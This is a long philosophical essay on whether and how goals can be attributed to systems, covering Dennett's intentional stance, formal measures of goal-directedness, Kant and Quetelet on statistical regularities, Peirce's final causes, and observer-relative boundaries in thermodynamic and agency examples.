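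The test shows that a pattern is real, but not that it is a goal. The even spread of a gas also has a very short description. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that even randomness is easy to compress if we want to reproduce only its typical behaviour, since we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. For goals to be real in Dennett's sense, the talk of goals should itself make the description shorter. "The gas wants to fill the room" is no shorter than "the gas fills the room" and predicts nothing more, whereas "the computer wants to win" replaces an impossibly long calculation.

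### Mild realism or useful fiction?

Dennett called his position mild realism. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of an object but help people describe the forces on it. The comparison did little to settle whether beliefs are real, because philosophers disagreed about whether centres of gravity are. Peter Smith objected that they are only useful fictions, and Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real.

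The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. Dennett required only a pattern in behaviour that people can rely on. He thought this still separated the intentional stance from astrology, because people can't reliably profit from betting on the patterns that astrologers describe.

Critics had some reason to read Dennett as saying that beliefs and goals are fictions. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a 1987 passage in which he sketched what he saw as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although people can hardly do without the words.

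Dennett's treatment of rival descriptions also encourages this reading. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what their friend Ella believes and wants. The theories make different mistakes in predicting her choices, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. If both are equally reliable and compact in the long run, Dennett says that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact determines which theory describes her actual beliefs. But then it is unclear in what sense Ella has the goals that either theory attributes to her.

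Dennett can reply that Brown and Jones, unlike a novelist, cannot decide how often they are right. That is a good reason to call the patterns real, but it still leaves no fact about which of two goals Ella has. Dennett thought such ties rarely matter in practice for human beings, because people are so complicated that few theories fit them well.

Simple systems can be interpreted in many more ways. A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the mechanism alone doesn't make temperature control its goal. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye to notice people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do, until only one interpretation is practical. On this view, a simple thermostat's goal is less definite than a person's, but the difference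 is one of degree.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test that still allows different interpretations. Under this test, a system clearly has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This should exclude patterns that come from the translation rather than the system, such as a game of chess that someone reads into the movements of a gas by using a long enough codebook.

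### A device, an environment and a success signal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of the idea, although they do not claim to capture everything in Dennett's account. They treat a system as a device that produces an output and receives an input at each step. Its next output may depend on all its earlier inputs and outputs, and may be partly random. The observer ignores the device's internal workings but knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs.

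The observer then imagines an environment that receives the device's outputs and supplies its inputs. At each step, the environment also produces a signal for success or no success, which the device cannot detect. The observer may ascribe this goal to the device if its behaviour is optimal in that environment, meaning that no other behaviour would have a higher probability of at least one success.

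The imagined environment represents the device's supposed beliefs and desires, so it can be very different from the real one. For the cat, the observer can imagine a hole with a live mouse in it and count a catch as success. The cat may then have the goal of catching a mouse even though there is none nearby. This solves the problem of missing goals, a serious difficulty for definitions based on persistence and plasticity.

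An ascription of a goal should also make sense from one step to the next. McGregor and colleagues prove that a device optimal in one environment remains optimal as the observer updates the environment to reflect what has happened. Unexpectedly, the update must assume that there has been no success yet.

Suppose the first step has a 0.9 probability of success, and the device cannot tell whether it succeeded. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, but only action B would bring a success if it failed. Choosing A leaves the probability of at least one success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. To maximise that probability, the device should act as if the first step had failed, even though it probably succeeded.

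### Every system has a goal, and few goals specify a system

McGregor and colleagues show that every system qualifies for a goal under this rule, though some of the attributions are trivial. A stricter condition is that the device's behaviour must be the only optimal behaviour in the imagined environment, so that anyone who knew the goal could work out exactly what the device would do. They prove that a device can meet this condition if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its past inputs and outputs completely fix what it does next.

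Random devices fail because their behaviour is never the only optimal one. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide between left and right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by going left and by going right. If these differ, always taking the better direction would be an improvement. If they are equal, always going left would do just as well.

For any deterministic device, an observer can invent an environment in which the device's actual behaviour is the only way to be sure of succeeding eventually. Suppose the environment sends every possible input from time to time, and at each step gives a one-in-ten chance of success to any device that has so far behaved exactly as this one does. A single departure from that behaviour makes success impossible from then on.

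The result changes if the observer compares the device only with others that have the same limitations. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by McGregor and colleagues, uses a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she leaves the road too early, and if she never does, she misses her exit. If she turns off with probability *p* at each exit, her chance of success is (1 − *p*)*p*, which peaks at one in four when *p* is one half. Among drivers with no memory, turning off with probability one half is therefore the only optimal behaviour, so a goal can specify it.

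### Goals that explain nothing

In this framework, every system can have a goal. If the environment signals success at every step, whatever the device does, all behaviour succeeds with probability 1 and is therefore optimal. The observer may then ascribe the goal of succeeding in this environment to the cat, the thermostat, the gas and the lectern.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse looking for cheese on a grid where a black hole has replaced the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so nobody can tell whether it is wandering at random or pursuing black holes perfectly.

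The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every course of action earns the same total, so a reward of zero makes any behaviour optimal and therefore fits whatever the agent does. Researchers in this field usually know the agent's environment and need to infer only the reward. McGregor and colleagues let the observer invent both, which leaves even more freedom.

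The environment that penalises any departure from the device's actual behaviour is uninformative for the opposite reason. Only that behaviour achieves the goal, so stating the goal just redescribes the behaviour. Saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is has the same defect.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, and that it gives no way to tell which ascriptions are better. They also doubt that we can distinguish agents from everything else by their behaviour. Their results support this doubt if optimality is the only test, but an observer could also require a goal to be useful.

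### Making a goal earn its place

The natural reply to these trivial cases is Dennett's reply about the lectern, that a goal should count only if it improves prediction or gives a shorter description. One way to apply this is to penalise complicated goals, so that a goal which spells out every move has no net advantage. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the improvement in prediction. Its main example is another mouse, although the measure is intended for assessing artificial intelligence systems.

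A mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese does not determine how often it succeeds in getting it. So for each possible rate of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the behaviour that is as random as possible while achieving that rate. They then choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse does, which here is going towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

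They score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does. The cheese hypothesis scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Someone who assumed no goal would give each direction a probability of one half and score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, and one that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

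Under this measure, trivial goals give zero gain. If the mouse is certain to succeed whatever it does, assuming that it wants to succeed doesn't help predict its moves. The gain is also zero for a lectern that can only stay put, because anyone can predict its behaviour perfectly without mentioning a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it, so a gas filling a room is little evidence that the gas has a goal. But when they scored the behaviour against whichever goal fitted it best, the score stayed high. The agent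 always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

The measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this. The problem of goals that merely copy behaviour returns if the observer treats the mouse's own moves as the outcome it wants, since every deterministic mouse then gets the maximum score. The observer has to choose outcomes separate from the behaviour, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

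A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. The cat at the empty hole therefore scores zero for catching a mouse, unless the observer includes other occasions when a mouse is there. This case was easy to explain with the imagined environment. Because the measure requires real predictive success, it excludes trivial goals but makes it harder to account for goals that are out of reach.

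### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can. One of their reasons extends the problem of the cat that might settle for cream. Experimenters can always describe a mouse's goal more finely, no matter how many other foods they offer it, so they can never test every distinction.

Another reason is that agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese and one moves away from it. It may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. An observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This would make the measure very hard to calculate for the wheat market, where every trader responds to the rest, although an answer may still exist.

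Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this to show that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the program may have been inadequate, as they admit, and because learning to sort data is very different from pursuing cheese.

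Their best point is that a score describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it. Such a relation can still be objective. A train's speed, for example, depends on what we measure it against, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the mouse's options, its surroundings and the outcome in question will both arrive at 0.19. The argument shows that they must first make those choices, and also choose a boundary, scale and time span, which may affect the answer too.

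### Fact, bias or heuristic?

Okasha considers whether a statement about a goal states an objective fact, reflects an anthropomorphic bias, or is a useful heuristic, which helps people make discoveries whether or not it is literally true. Dennett thinks it is an objective fact that the heuristic works as well as it does, so his view does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that "goal-directed" names a natural kind, a class like gold whose members share something important in nature. Unlike "function", the term is not widely used across biology. The things people call goal-directed also vary widely. Finding out how a salamander regrows a leg does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. And psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these cases have nothing in common except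 that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

The variety of mechanisms seems the strongest of these reasons. Biologists can describe goals without using the word "goal", as Okasha acknowledges, and a bias towards seeing purposes doesn't show that every purpose we see is imaginary. Dennett could accept that the mechanisms vary, since a broker can order 500 shares in countless ways. But the broker's order has the same effect on the market however it is made, and it is much less clear what a regrowing leg and a migrating salmon have in common. Goal-directedness could therefore be a real pattern in each case without being a natural kind.

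Okasha's own answer depends on the context. He thinks that some animals probably have goals in the sense of mental representations that guide their behaviour. One proposed test is to teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing to it. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting out of habit. Other animals only look as if they plan. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines they can see. The intentional stance may predict the spider's route well and still mislead a researcher about how the spider finds its way.

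Okasha defends goal language as a heuristic in evolutionary biology, even for animals that have no desires. A biologist may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she "wants" the queen's offspring to be raised instead. This treats the whole bee as an agent, which makes sense only because her traits mostly evolved to serve one end, passing on the genes she carries. A worker does this mainly by helping her relatives reproduce. Okasha calls this unity among her traits a real pattern that biologists would miss if they listed each trait's function separately.

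Treating an organism as an agent with a single goal sometimes fails to explain its behaviour. An ant infected with a liver fluke still forages in ways that help it survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle.

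## The view that statistical regularity is itself a kind of purpose

An actuary can predict roughly how many people in a large country will marry next year without knowing what any of them wants. Dennett would see no goal in this, because assuming that the country wants a certain number of weddings doesn't improve the forecast. Kant, however, treated such regularities as a clue to a purpose in nature, and Peirce widened the idea of an end until it could include some of them.

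### Kant and the marriage tables

Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) starts from official tables of marriages, births and deaths and arrives at a purpose for the whole of human history. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever the truth about free will, human actions are events in nature and follow universal laws.
2. People choose whether to marry, and their choices also affect births and deaths, so nobody would expect to be able to calculate the numbers in advance. Yet the annual tables of large countries show stable numbers. The weather is similar, since it varies unpredictably but still keeps plants growing and rivers flowing.
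3. Human history may therefore show a regular movement when we look at it as a whole, even if individual lives look chaotic.
4. People neither act purely on instinct, as bees and beavers do, nor follow a plan they have all agreed on. Any overall purpose in history must therefore be nature's, and people must serve it without knowing.
5. Nature intends every capacity of a creature to develop fully. Human reason needs many generations for this, because each life is so short.
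6. Reason can develop fully only under a just constitution and lawful relations between states, so history is moving towards both.

Kant also explained how nature could use people who do not share its purpose. They want company, but they also want everything their own way, a combination he called "unsocial sociability". The resulting rivalry makes them work and develop their talents. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree on its own grows crooked. He argued that rivalry between states eventually has a similar effect, as the burden of fighting and preparing for wars pushes them into a league of nations.

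The tables do not support the move from regularity to purpose, which comes after the third step. They show that certain numbers stay about the same. A purpose in history would require change in a particular direction and some reason to think that the change happens for the sake of its result. Kant gets both from the fifth step, which he bases on animals' bodies. He thought that an organ without a use would contradict the idea of purpose in nature. Since Darwin, biologists have explained useful organs by natural selection, which also allows for useless ones, such as the remnants of eyes in some blind cave fish.

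Kant saw that he was extending purpose from the parts of nature to the whole, and asked whether it was reasonable to accept purpose in the parts but deny it to the whole. It can be, since the wheat market need not have a purpose just because every trader in it has one.

Kant did not claim to have proved his conclusion, and he admitted that a history written to fit an idea of where the world must be going might look like a mere romance. He offered the idea as a "guiding thread" for arranging events that would otherwise seem planless, and said he did not want to replace the work of ordinary historians. He also thought that believing in the goal could help to bring it about. Elsewhere he was bolder, writing that nature "wills" discord. Translations also differ. In one, people advance "as if" they were following a guiding thread, while in H. S. Reiss's they are unwittingly guided along a course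 that nature intends. The cautious version suits the argument better, since Kant thought that experience had so far revealed very little of the path.

### A yearly quota of crimes

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found the same kind of stability in crime. Each year from 1826 to 1829, French courts tried about 7,000 people for serious offences and convicted between 60 and 63 per cent of them. Quetelet concluded that society prepares the crimes and the criminals only carry them out.

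Adolphe Quetelet treated the average as something like a target. The chest measurements of several thousand Scottish soldiers formed a bell-shaped curve, and he compared the soldiers to imperfect copies of a single statue. But many small, independent influences can produce such a curve without any target, and aiming at a target may produce a different curve. In *Logic II*, a manuscript of 1902, Peirce considered a craftsman in ancient Egypt who ground down stone weights until they were just light enough to pass. Most of his weights would be close to the heaviest he allowed, so their curve would rise to that limit and then stop abruptly.

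The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle drew a more fatalistic conclusion in his *History of Civilization in England*, which began to appear in 1857. London had between 213 and 266 suicides a year from 1846 to 1850, and Buckle argued that a given state of society makes a certain number of suicides inevitable. He also thought that the number of marriages depended on wages and the price of grain, not on people's feelings.

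Many of Quetelet's readers took this regularity as a threat to free will. But the yearly total of suicides is only the sum of what individuals do, not a quota that has to be filled. If one person decides against suicide, the total is one lower, and nobody has to take her place. Such totals also change when conditions change, and Quetelet hoped that better laws would reduce crime. Large totals can be steady whether or not each person chooses freely, so the tables could not settle the dispute. Hacking (1983) treats the confusions of this period as part of a wider change in which belief in determinism gradually declined.

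In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell told a scientific audience that gases show the same kind of regularity that had amazed Buckle. Peirce took up the comparison four years later and added Darwin to it. Nobody could predict what a particular molecule would do, or how selection would affect a particular animal, but Maxwell and Darwin could both predict what would happen in the long run. In *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, Short (2007) suggests that these two sciences inspired Peirce's theory of final causes.

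### Peirce's final causes

"Final cause" is the traditional name for Aristotle's idea of the end for the sake of which something happens. In *Logic II*, Peirce called it a widespread mistake to think every final cause is a purpose, since a purpose is only the most familiar kind. He defined final causation as how a general kind of result comes about, by one route or another. In efficient causation, by contrast, particular conditions compel the next change, whatever kind of result it leads to.

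Charles Peirce illustrates the difference between final and efficient causation with a hunter who shoots at a flying eagle. The hunter aims a little ahead of the bird because he wants to hit it, which is final causation. After the bullet leaves the rifle, only efficient causation acts on it, so it does not change course if the eagle swerves.

Hulswit's *Teleology: A Peircean Critique of Ernst Mayr's Theory* (1996) explains that a final cause is a general kind of outcome, a possibility that may or may not become real, rather than a future event. Many different pies would satisfy someone who wants an apple pie, so her end is that kind of pie and not the particular one she later eats. This account also fits the cat at the empty mouse hole, which wants a mouse but not necessarily the one that died.

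Peirce added that if something blocks one causal route to an end, an independent route will, within limits, bring about the same result. This is very close to plasticity. Hulswit illustrates it with a bus and a tram. Both have a terminus, but only the bus can take another street when the road is closed.

In 1898 Peirce applied these ideas to physics, noting that some processes move irreversibly toward a final state. He suggested calling them "finious", in case "teleological" was too strong a word. A gas spreading through a room would qualify, but the marriage figures in Kant's tables would not, because they stay about the same.

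Short uses an example from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger to show how purple dye can spread evenly through water without anything driving it. Suppose there are 1,000 dye molecules to the left of an imaginary line and 100 to the right, and each has a 1 per cent chance of crossing the line in the next second. About ten will cross to the right and one to the left. The dye therefore moves to the right overall, although no molecule is more likely to go right than left, and the net movement stops when the numbers are equal. Different collisions would have led to the same even spread. Peirce wrote of the similar case of gases that "force has very little to do with it".

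### The court and the sheriff

Peirce compared final causation to a court and efficient causation to the sheriff who carries out its orders. Without a sheriff, the court's decisions would change nothing. Peirce thought efficient causes depended even more on final ones. A sheriff without a court could still use force, but an efficient cause that followed no law could not produce an effect.

The sheriff stands for the fact that the law takes effect in particular events. Short warns against thinking of the sheriff as an agent who makes nature obey its laws, because we would then have to explain what makes the agent obey.

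On Hulswit's reading of Peirce, every event has a final side, an efficient side and an element of chance. Peirce believed that nothing follows the laws of mechanics exactly, and that small departures from them make different routes to an end possible. So-called mechanical processes depart from the laws so little that they have a very low degree of finality. Peirce even wrote that gravity might be considered a final cause, because it brings things towards the centre of the earth. *Un acercamiento al carácter teleológico de la naturaleza* (De Boeck, 2019) interprets Peirce in the same way.

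This raises Nagel's problem with the marble in the bowl again. If gravity is a final cause, it is hard to find anything that lacks one. Short thinks Peirce is wrong here by his own standard, because a law's relation to the events it governs is not a process that reaches one kind of result by various means.

### Hulswit against Mayr

Mayr called processes such as the cooling of hot iron "teleomatic" and reserved goal-directedness for processes guided by a program. Hulswit argues that none of Mayr's reasons justifies a fundamental division between the two. Mayr said teleomatic processes reach their end automatically, but he also held that programmed processes are strictly mechanical, which seems to make them automatic too. He said the iron stops cooling when a potential runs out, but a sprinter also uses up her potential. And if a program is whatever leads a process to a given end, a law of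 nature seems to be a program.

The last argument uses the word "program" too broadly. Two salmon under the same laws of nature can head for different streams because they remember different streams, but two identical stones dropped from the same height cannot differ in this way. Mayr could therefore say that one system can have a program that another lacks, whereas a law of nature applies to both.

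Hulswit is more convincing about what a program is. Mayr thought a program was material and so could act as an ordinary cause. But different materials can carry the same instructions, and the instructions lead to a general kind of end by different routes. Hulswit therefore concludes that a program is a good example of what Peirce meant by a final cause. Mayr could accept that the instructions are general and still insist that each copy has its effects through its material.

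Mayr thought survival was much too general to be a goal. If such outcomes counted as goals, he argued, extinction would be the goal of every evolutionary line, since 99.9 per cent of them have died out. Hulswit answers that goals are always general, and that a final cause has to explain the process that leads to it, whereas extinction does not explain how a line evolved. This is a good reply, but it raises the question of whether the even spread of a gas explains its behaviour or only describes its final state.

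### Direction without purpose

Short argues that a gas spreads out evenly because almost all the possible arrangements of its molecules are evenly spread. This explanation cites the kind of result without mentioning any particular push. Short calls such explanations "anisotropic" because they account for the direction of a process. He contrasts them with the usual explanation of radioactive decay, in which a physicist derives a probability from known conditions. With a gas, the physicist can be almost certain of the outcome without knowing where any molecule is.

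But Short doesn't call the gas teleological. He thinks Peirce was right to hesitate in 1898 and wrong to define final causes so broadly in 1902. Short would limit final causes to kinds of result that a person or nature selects for. Such results exist because they are of the selected kind, not because that kind covers most of the possibilities. Hardly any arrangement of matter can see clearly, yet eyes with lenses have evolved several times because natural selection kept lenses for improving vision.

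Short places the structures studied by the chemist Ilya Prigogine between the gas and the eye. These structures last only while matter or energy flows through them. A chance fluctuation can start one, and it then tends to persist because of the kind of organisation it has. Short holds that such a structure has a final cause but not a purpose, because a purpose requires something that either acts for the result or exists as a means to it.

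On Short's account, an animal acts for a purpose if it varies its behaviour when it fails and settles on what works, and if selection produced this way of behaving. Short extends this to some groups. Ants wander in all directions until one finds food, and the rest follow its trail, so he thinks the colony itself acts purposefully. He excludes thermostats and guided missiles because they do not select among random variations.

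The wheat market would probably fail his test. Traders change their offers when they cannot sell, so each of them acts for a purpose. Many different trades can lead to the settled price, as Peirce's broad definition requires, but nobody keeps or drops an offer because of its effect on the balance between supply and demand. That balance explains where the price settles, but no person or selection process selects for it.

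### Two kinds of end in Peirce

Reynolds (1997), in *Irreversibility and Evolution in Peirce's Cosmology*, finds two separate models of directed processes in Peirce's work. One relies on the law of large numbers, by which totals and averages settle down as independent events accumulate. It gives a process only what Reynolds calls a weak "stochastic telos", or statistical end. The other relies on the law of habit, by which something that has happened once becomes more likely to happen again. It gives a process a much stronger end, similar to a goal that someone deliberately pursues.

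People crossing a field by one of two routes illustrate the difference. If each person chooses independently and 60 per cent prefer the left, the share on the left will settle near 60 per cent, whatever the first few people do. If people instead prefer to walk where others have trodden down the grass, the first few may determine which route most people take.

Peirce tried to show how the stronger kind of end could develop from the weaker one, partly through a theory of the molecules in protoplasm, the living material of cells. But Reynolds argues that Peirce never clearly separated the two models and sometimes used both to explain the same thing, though if one is enough, the other is redundant. The two models also seem incompatible as explanations of the laws of nature. The law of large numbers, as Peirce used it, assumes that events are independent, while a habit makes later events depend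 on earlier ones.

In *The universe works on a math equation...*, Jarrott (2018) reconstructs Peirce's view so that individual events governed by a law do not influence one another. On this reconstruction, habits belong to the universe as a whole, and the law of habit is a special case of the law of large numbers. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes nature's habits less like a person's, which do depend on what she has done before. Physics then gives less support to the stronger kind of end than Peirce wanted.

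### Objections and Peircean replies

The most obvious objection to calling the gas's even spread an end is that its molecules tend to spread out without trying to, just as a coin tends to land heads half the time. Peirce can agree, because his definition of a final cause requires only a general result that comes about by various routes. His reply is consistent, but he and his critic then agree about everything the gas does and disagree only about whether to call its even spread a final cause.

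This reply is harder for Hulswit to give, because he holds that final causes have an inherent drive towards realisation. He criticises an earlier paper by Short for treating statistical laws as tautologies, which have no such drive. But the dye spreads without one. If by "drive" Hulswit means something other than a force, he needs to explain what it adds to the random motion of the molecules.

Another objection is that nothing counts as failure for a gas. If all its molecules happened to gather in one corner, nothing would have gone wrong. Even the statistical law would not have been broken, since it makes such an event extremely unlikely but not impossible. Short has a good answer for eyes and animals. Like defenders of the selected effects view, he can say that a defective eye is still for seeing, and that an animal whose behaviour fails will try something else. But this answer relies on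 selection, so it gives up the claim that the gas has a purpose. Anyone who keeps Peirce's broader definition must accept that some final causes set no standard of success.

The remaining objection is that the molecules and their starting positions may explain everything, including the statistical law. In reply, Short imagines demons who can track every molecule but know very little about statistics. They calculate how heat moves through one unevenly heated gas and find that the temperature evens out. They repeat the calculation for millions of other starting states and almost always get the same result. Each calculation explains one case, but the agreement between cases looks to them like an amazing coincidence, because only statistical reasoning would make it unsurprising.

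Like Dennett's argument about the Martians, this one shows that a complete list of particle movements can leave a general pattern unexplained. That is a good reason to keep statistical explanations even when mechanical ones are available, but a much weaker reason to think that the gas's even spread causes anything. The demons lack a way to count the possible arrangements of particles and a reason to treat those arrangements as equally likely. They could acquire both without concluding that the gas has a purpose.

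Starting conditions also matter more than the reply suggests. A gas that has spread out evenly shows no overall direction, although its molecules move as before. An explanation of why it spread out must also mention that it started in one corner.

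## Does the answer change with the boundary, grain and time span chosen?

An observer has to draw a boundary, choose a grain (how fine the description is) and decide how long to watch before saying whether a system has a goal. Because the observer makes these choices, some writers conclude that the observer also creates the goal.

### From many starts to one end

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues for this conclusion in detail, starting from plasticity. When a cell copies its DNA, chemical units that can start in countless arrangements end up in one particular sequence. In a football match, the ball can start anywhere on the pitch and still end up in the goal.

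She describes the change as a fall in entropy, which here means the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a system's state. Each question is worth one bit if both answers are equally likely. It takes many questions to locate the ball during play but hardly any once it is in the net. Someone who sees it there cannot tell from the ball alone where the move began, so information about its starting point is lost.

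The laws of physics, however, are reversible. A complete description of the world at one moment fixes the past as well as the future, so information about the start never disappears. Any that seems lost must have moved into something the observer isn't tracking, such as the players' memories or the heat they give off. An observer who tracked everything would find no fall in entropy. Samengo concludes that a goal appears only if the observer draws a boundary that leaves the missing information outside.

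### Ten molecules and a demon

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Suppose there are ten molecules, each equally likely to start in either chamber, and the observer records only which chamber each one is in. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible starting arrangements, so the gas starts with an entropy of 10 bits. At the end all ten molecules are on the left, a single arrangement with an entropy of 0.

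To work the door, the demon has to find out where each molecule is, and it records one bit for each in its memory. The memory starts blank and ends in one of 1,024 states, one for each way the gas could have started.

| | Entropy at the start (bits) | Entropy at the end (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas alone | 10 | 0 |
| Demon's memory alone | 0 | 10 |
| Gas and memory together | 10 | 10 |

An observer who leaves the demon out of the system sees the gas gather on the left however it starts, so by Samengo's test the gas has the goal of shrinking. An observer who includes the demon finds that each of the 1,024 possible starts leads to a different end, so the larger system has no goal by the same test.

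The demon can't go on like this for ever, because its memory fills up. According to Landauer's principle, clearing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, report that many physicists accept the principle without question, while some philosophers reject it. If it is right, anything that keeps reaching its goal must keep getting rid of disorder. An animal does this by taking in glucose and oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, water and heat.

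Samengo also holds the converse, that any system whose entropy falls in repeated trials can be said to have a goal. This seems too broad. Pieces of iron at many different temperatures all cool to room temperature, and the information about how hot they were passes into the air. By this criterion, the iron would have a goal, although its cooling is one of Mayr's standard examples of a process without one.

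The test also seems too strict about the demon. If someone pushed a molecule back to the right, the demon would let it return to the left, at least while the demon had memory to spare. Nagel would look for the goal in the gas and demon together, because that system contains the parts that make the correction. Under Samengo's test, that system has no goal but the gas does, even though the gas does nothing to correct itself. A fall in the gas's entropy may show that something has steered it, but that could be something outside the gas, such as the demon.

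### Choosing what to track

Grain matters as much as the boundary. Suppose someone releases gas in one of a room's eight corners, chosen at random, and an observer records only how the gas is spread. In this coarse description, eight equally likely starting states lead to the same even spread, so 3 bits of information about the start are lost. An observer who followed every molecule would find those bits in the molecules' exact positions and speeds. The spreading gas therefore has a goal under Samengo's test in the coarse description, but not in the molecular one.

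In a discussion hosted by the physics institute FQXi, a reader of Samengo's essay objected that a system could have the goal of performing a computation that loses no information. For example, a clerk who puts messages into code loses no information, because each message has its own coded version. Samengo replied that a goal has to be reachable from many starting conditions, so the computation must lose information. But the clerk's work fits her definition at a coarser grain, where every message ends up in the same state, "correctly coded".

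If observers can choose what to track after the event, they can find a goal in almost anything. *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (Rovelli, 2015) describes a box of moving balls. Suppose someone films the balls, stops the film, and marks in red every ball that is then in the left half. When the film is played from the beginning, the red balls start out scattered and gather on the left as if they were heading there. If the person instead marks in yellow the balls that began on the right, the same film shows the yellow balls starting together and dispersing.

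The red balls don't have a goal, because they would not gather again if someone shook and filmed the box a second time. This suggests that observers should choose what to track before the trials begin. Samengo partly agrees, since she says that one successful car journey doesn't show that a car can drive itself. Yet she told another reader at FQXi that entropy falls in the evolution of bats only because we look back and name good echolocation as the goal. Without further evidence, we therefore have no more reason to attribute a goal to the evolution of the bats' hearing than to the red balls.

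### How long to watch

If Samengo's demon stops working at weekends and leaves the door open, the gas shrinks from Monday to Friday and spreads out again on Saturday. "The gas wants to shrink" is then a good summary of its behaviour on a Wednesday but a poor one for the whole week.

The time span also matters for Bourrat and Barron's cheetah, whose goal may be prey or offspring. If she gives up a chase to go back to her cubs, she has failed over five minutes but may have done the right thing over a year. We have to specify the period before we can say whether she achieved her goal.

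### Four choices about a thermostat

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They require an agent to have a boundary, to be the source of its own actions, to have a goal, and to adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each requirement depends on an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

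The boundary of a thermostat can be drawn to include the heater or leave it out. Abel and colleagues borrow a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on what that person is doing.

To be the source of its action, a system must produce the action itself rather than merely be moved by something else. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which treats a system as an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects. A thermostat whose heater is replaced with a cooler fails this test, because it still switches the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because designers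 who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat.

The third choice is what counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees could have the goal of sending that signal, and in inverse reinforcement learning a reward of zero fits any behaviour. An observer therefore needs another principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, to separate real goals from trivial ones.

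Adaptation raises a similar problem. A thermostat looks adaptive because it changes its output when the temperature changes. But it follows the same rule every day, so someone who reserves "adaptation" for changes in the rule will say that it never adapts.

Drawing a boundary or picking variables settles which thing we are describing, whereas deciding whether a fixed rule can be adaptive settles what a word means. Two people can agree on a hill's height in metres but disagree about whether it is high enough to be a mountain, and nobody would say that this makes the height depend on a frame. Abel and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that the boundary and the source of action depend on a frame than that goals and adaptation do. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

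### Is a relative fact still a fact?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency can't be an objective feature of a system if it depends on a frame. But velocity depends on a frame and is still objective. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 moves at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone who measures her velocity relative to the ground and gets 25 has made a mistake.

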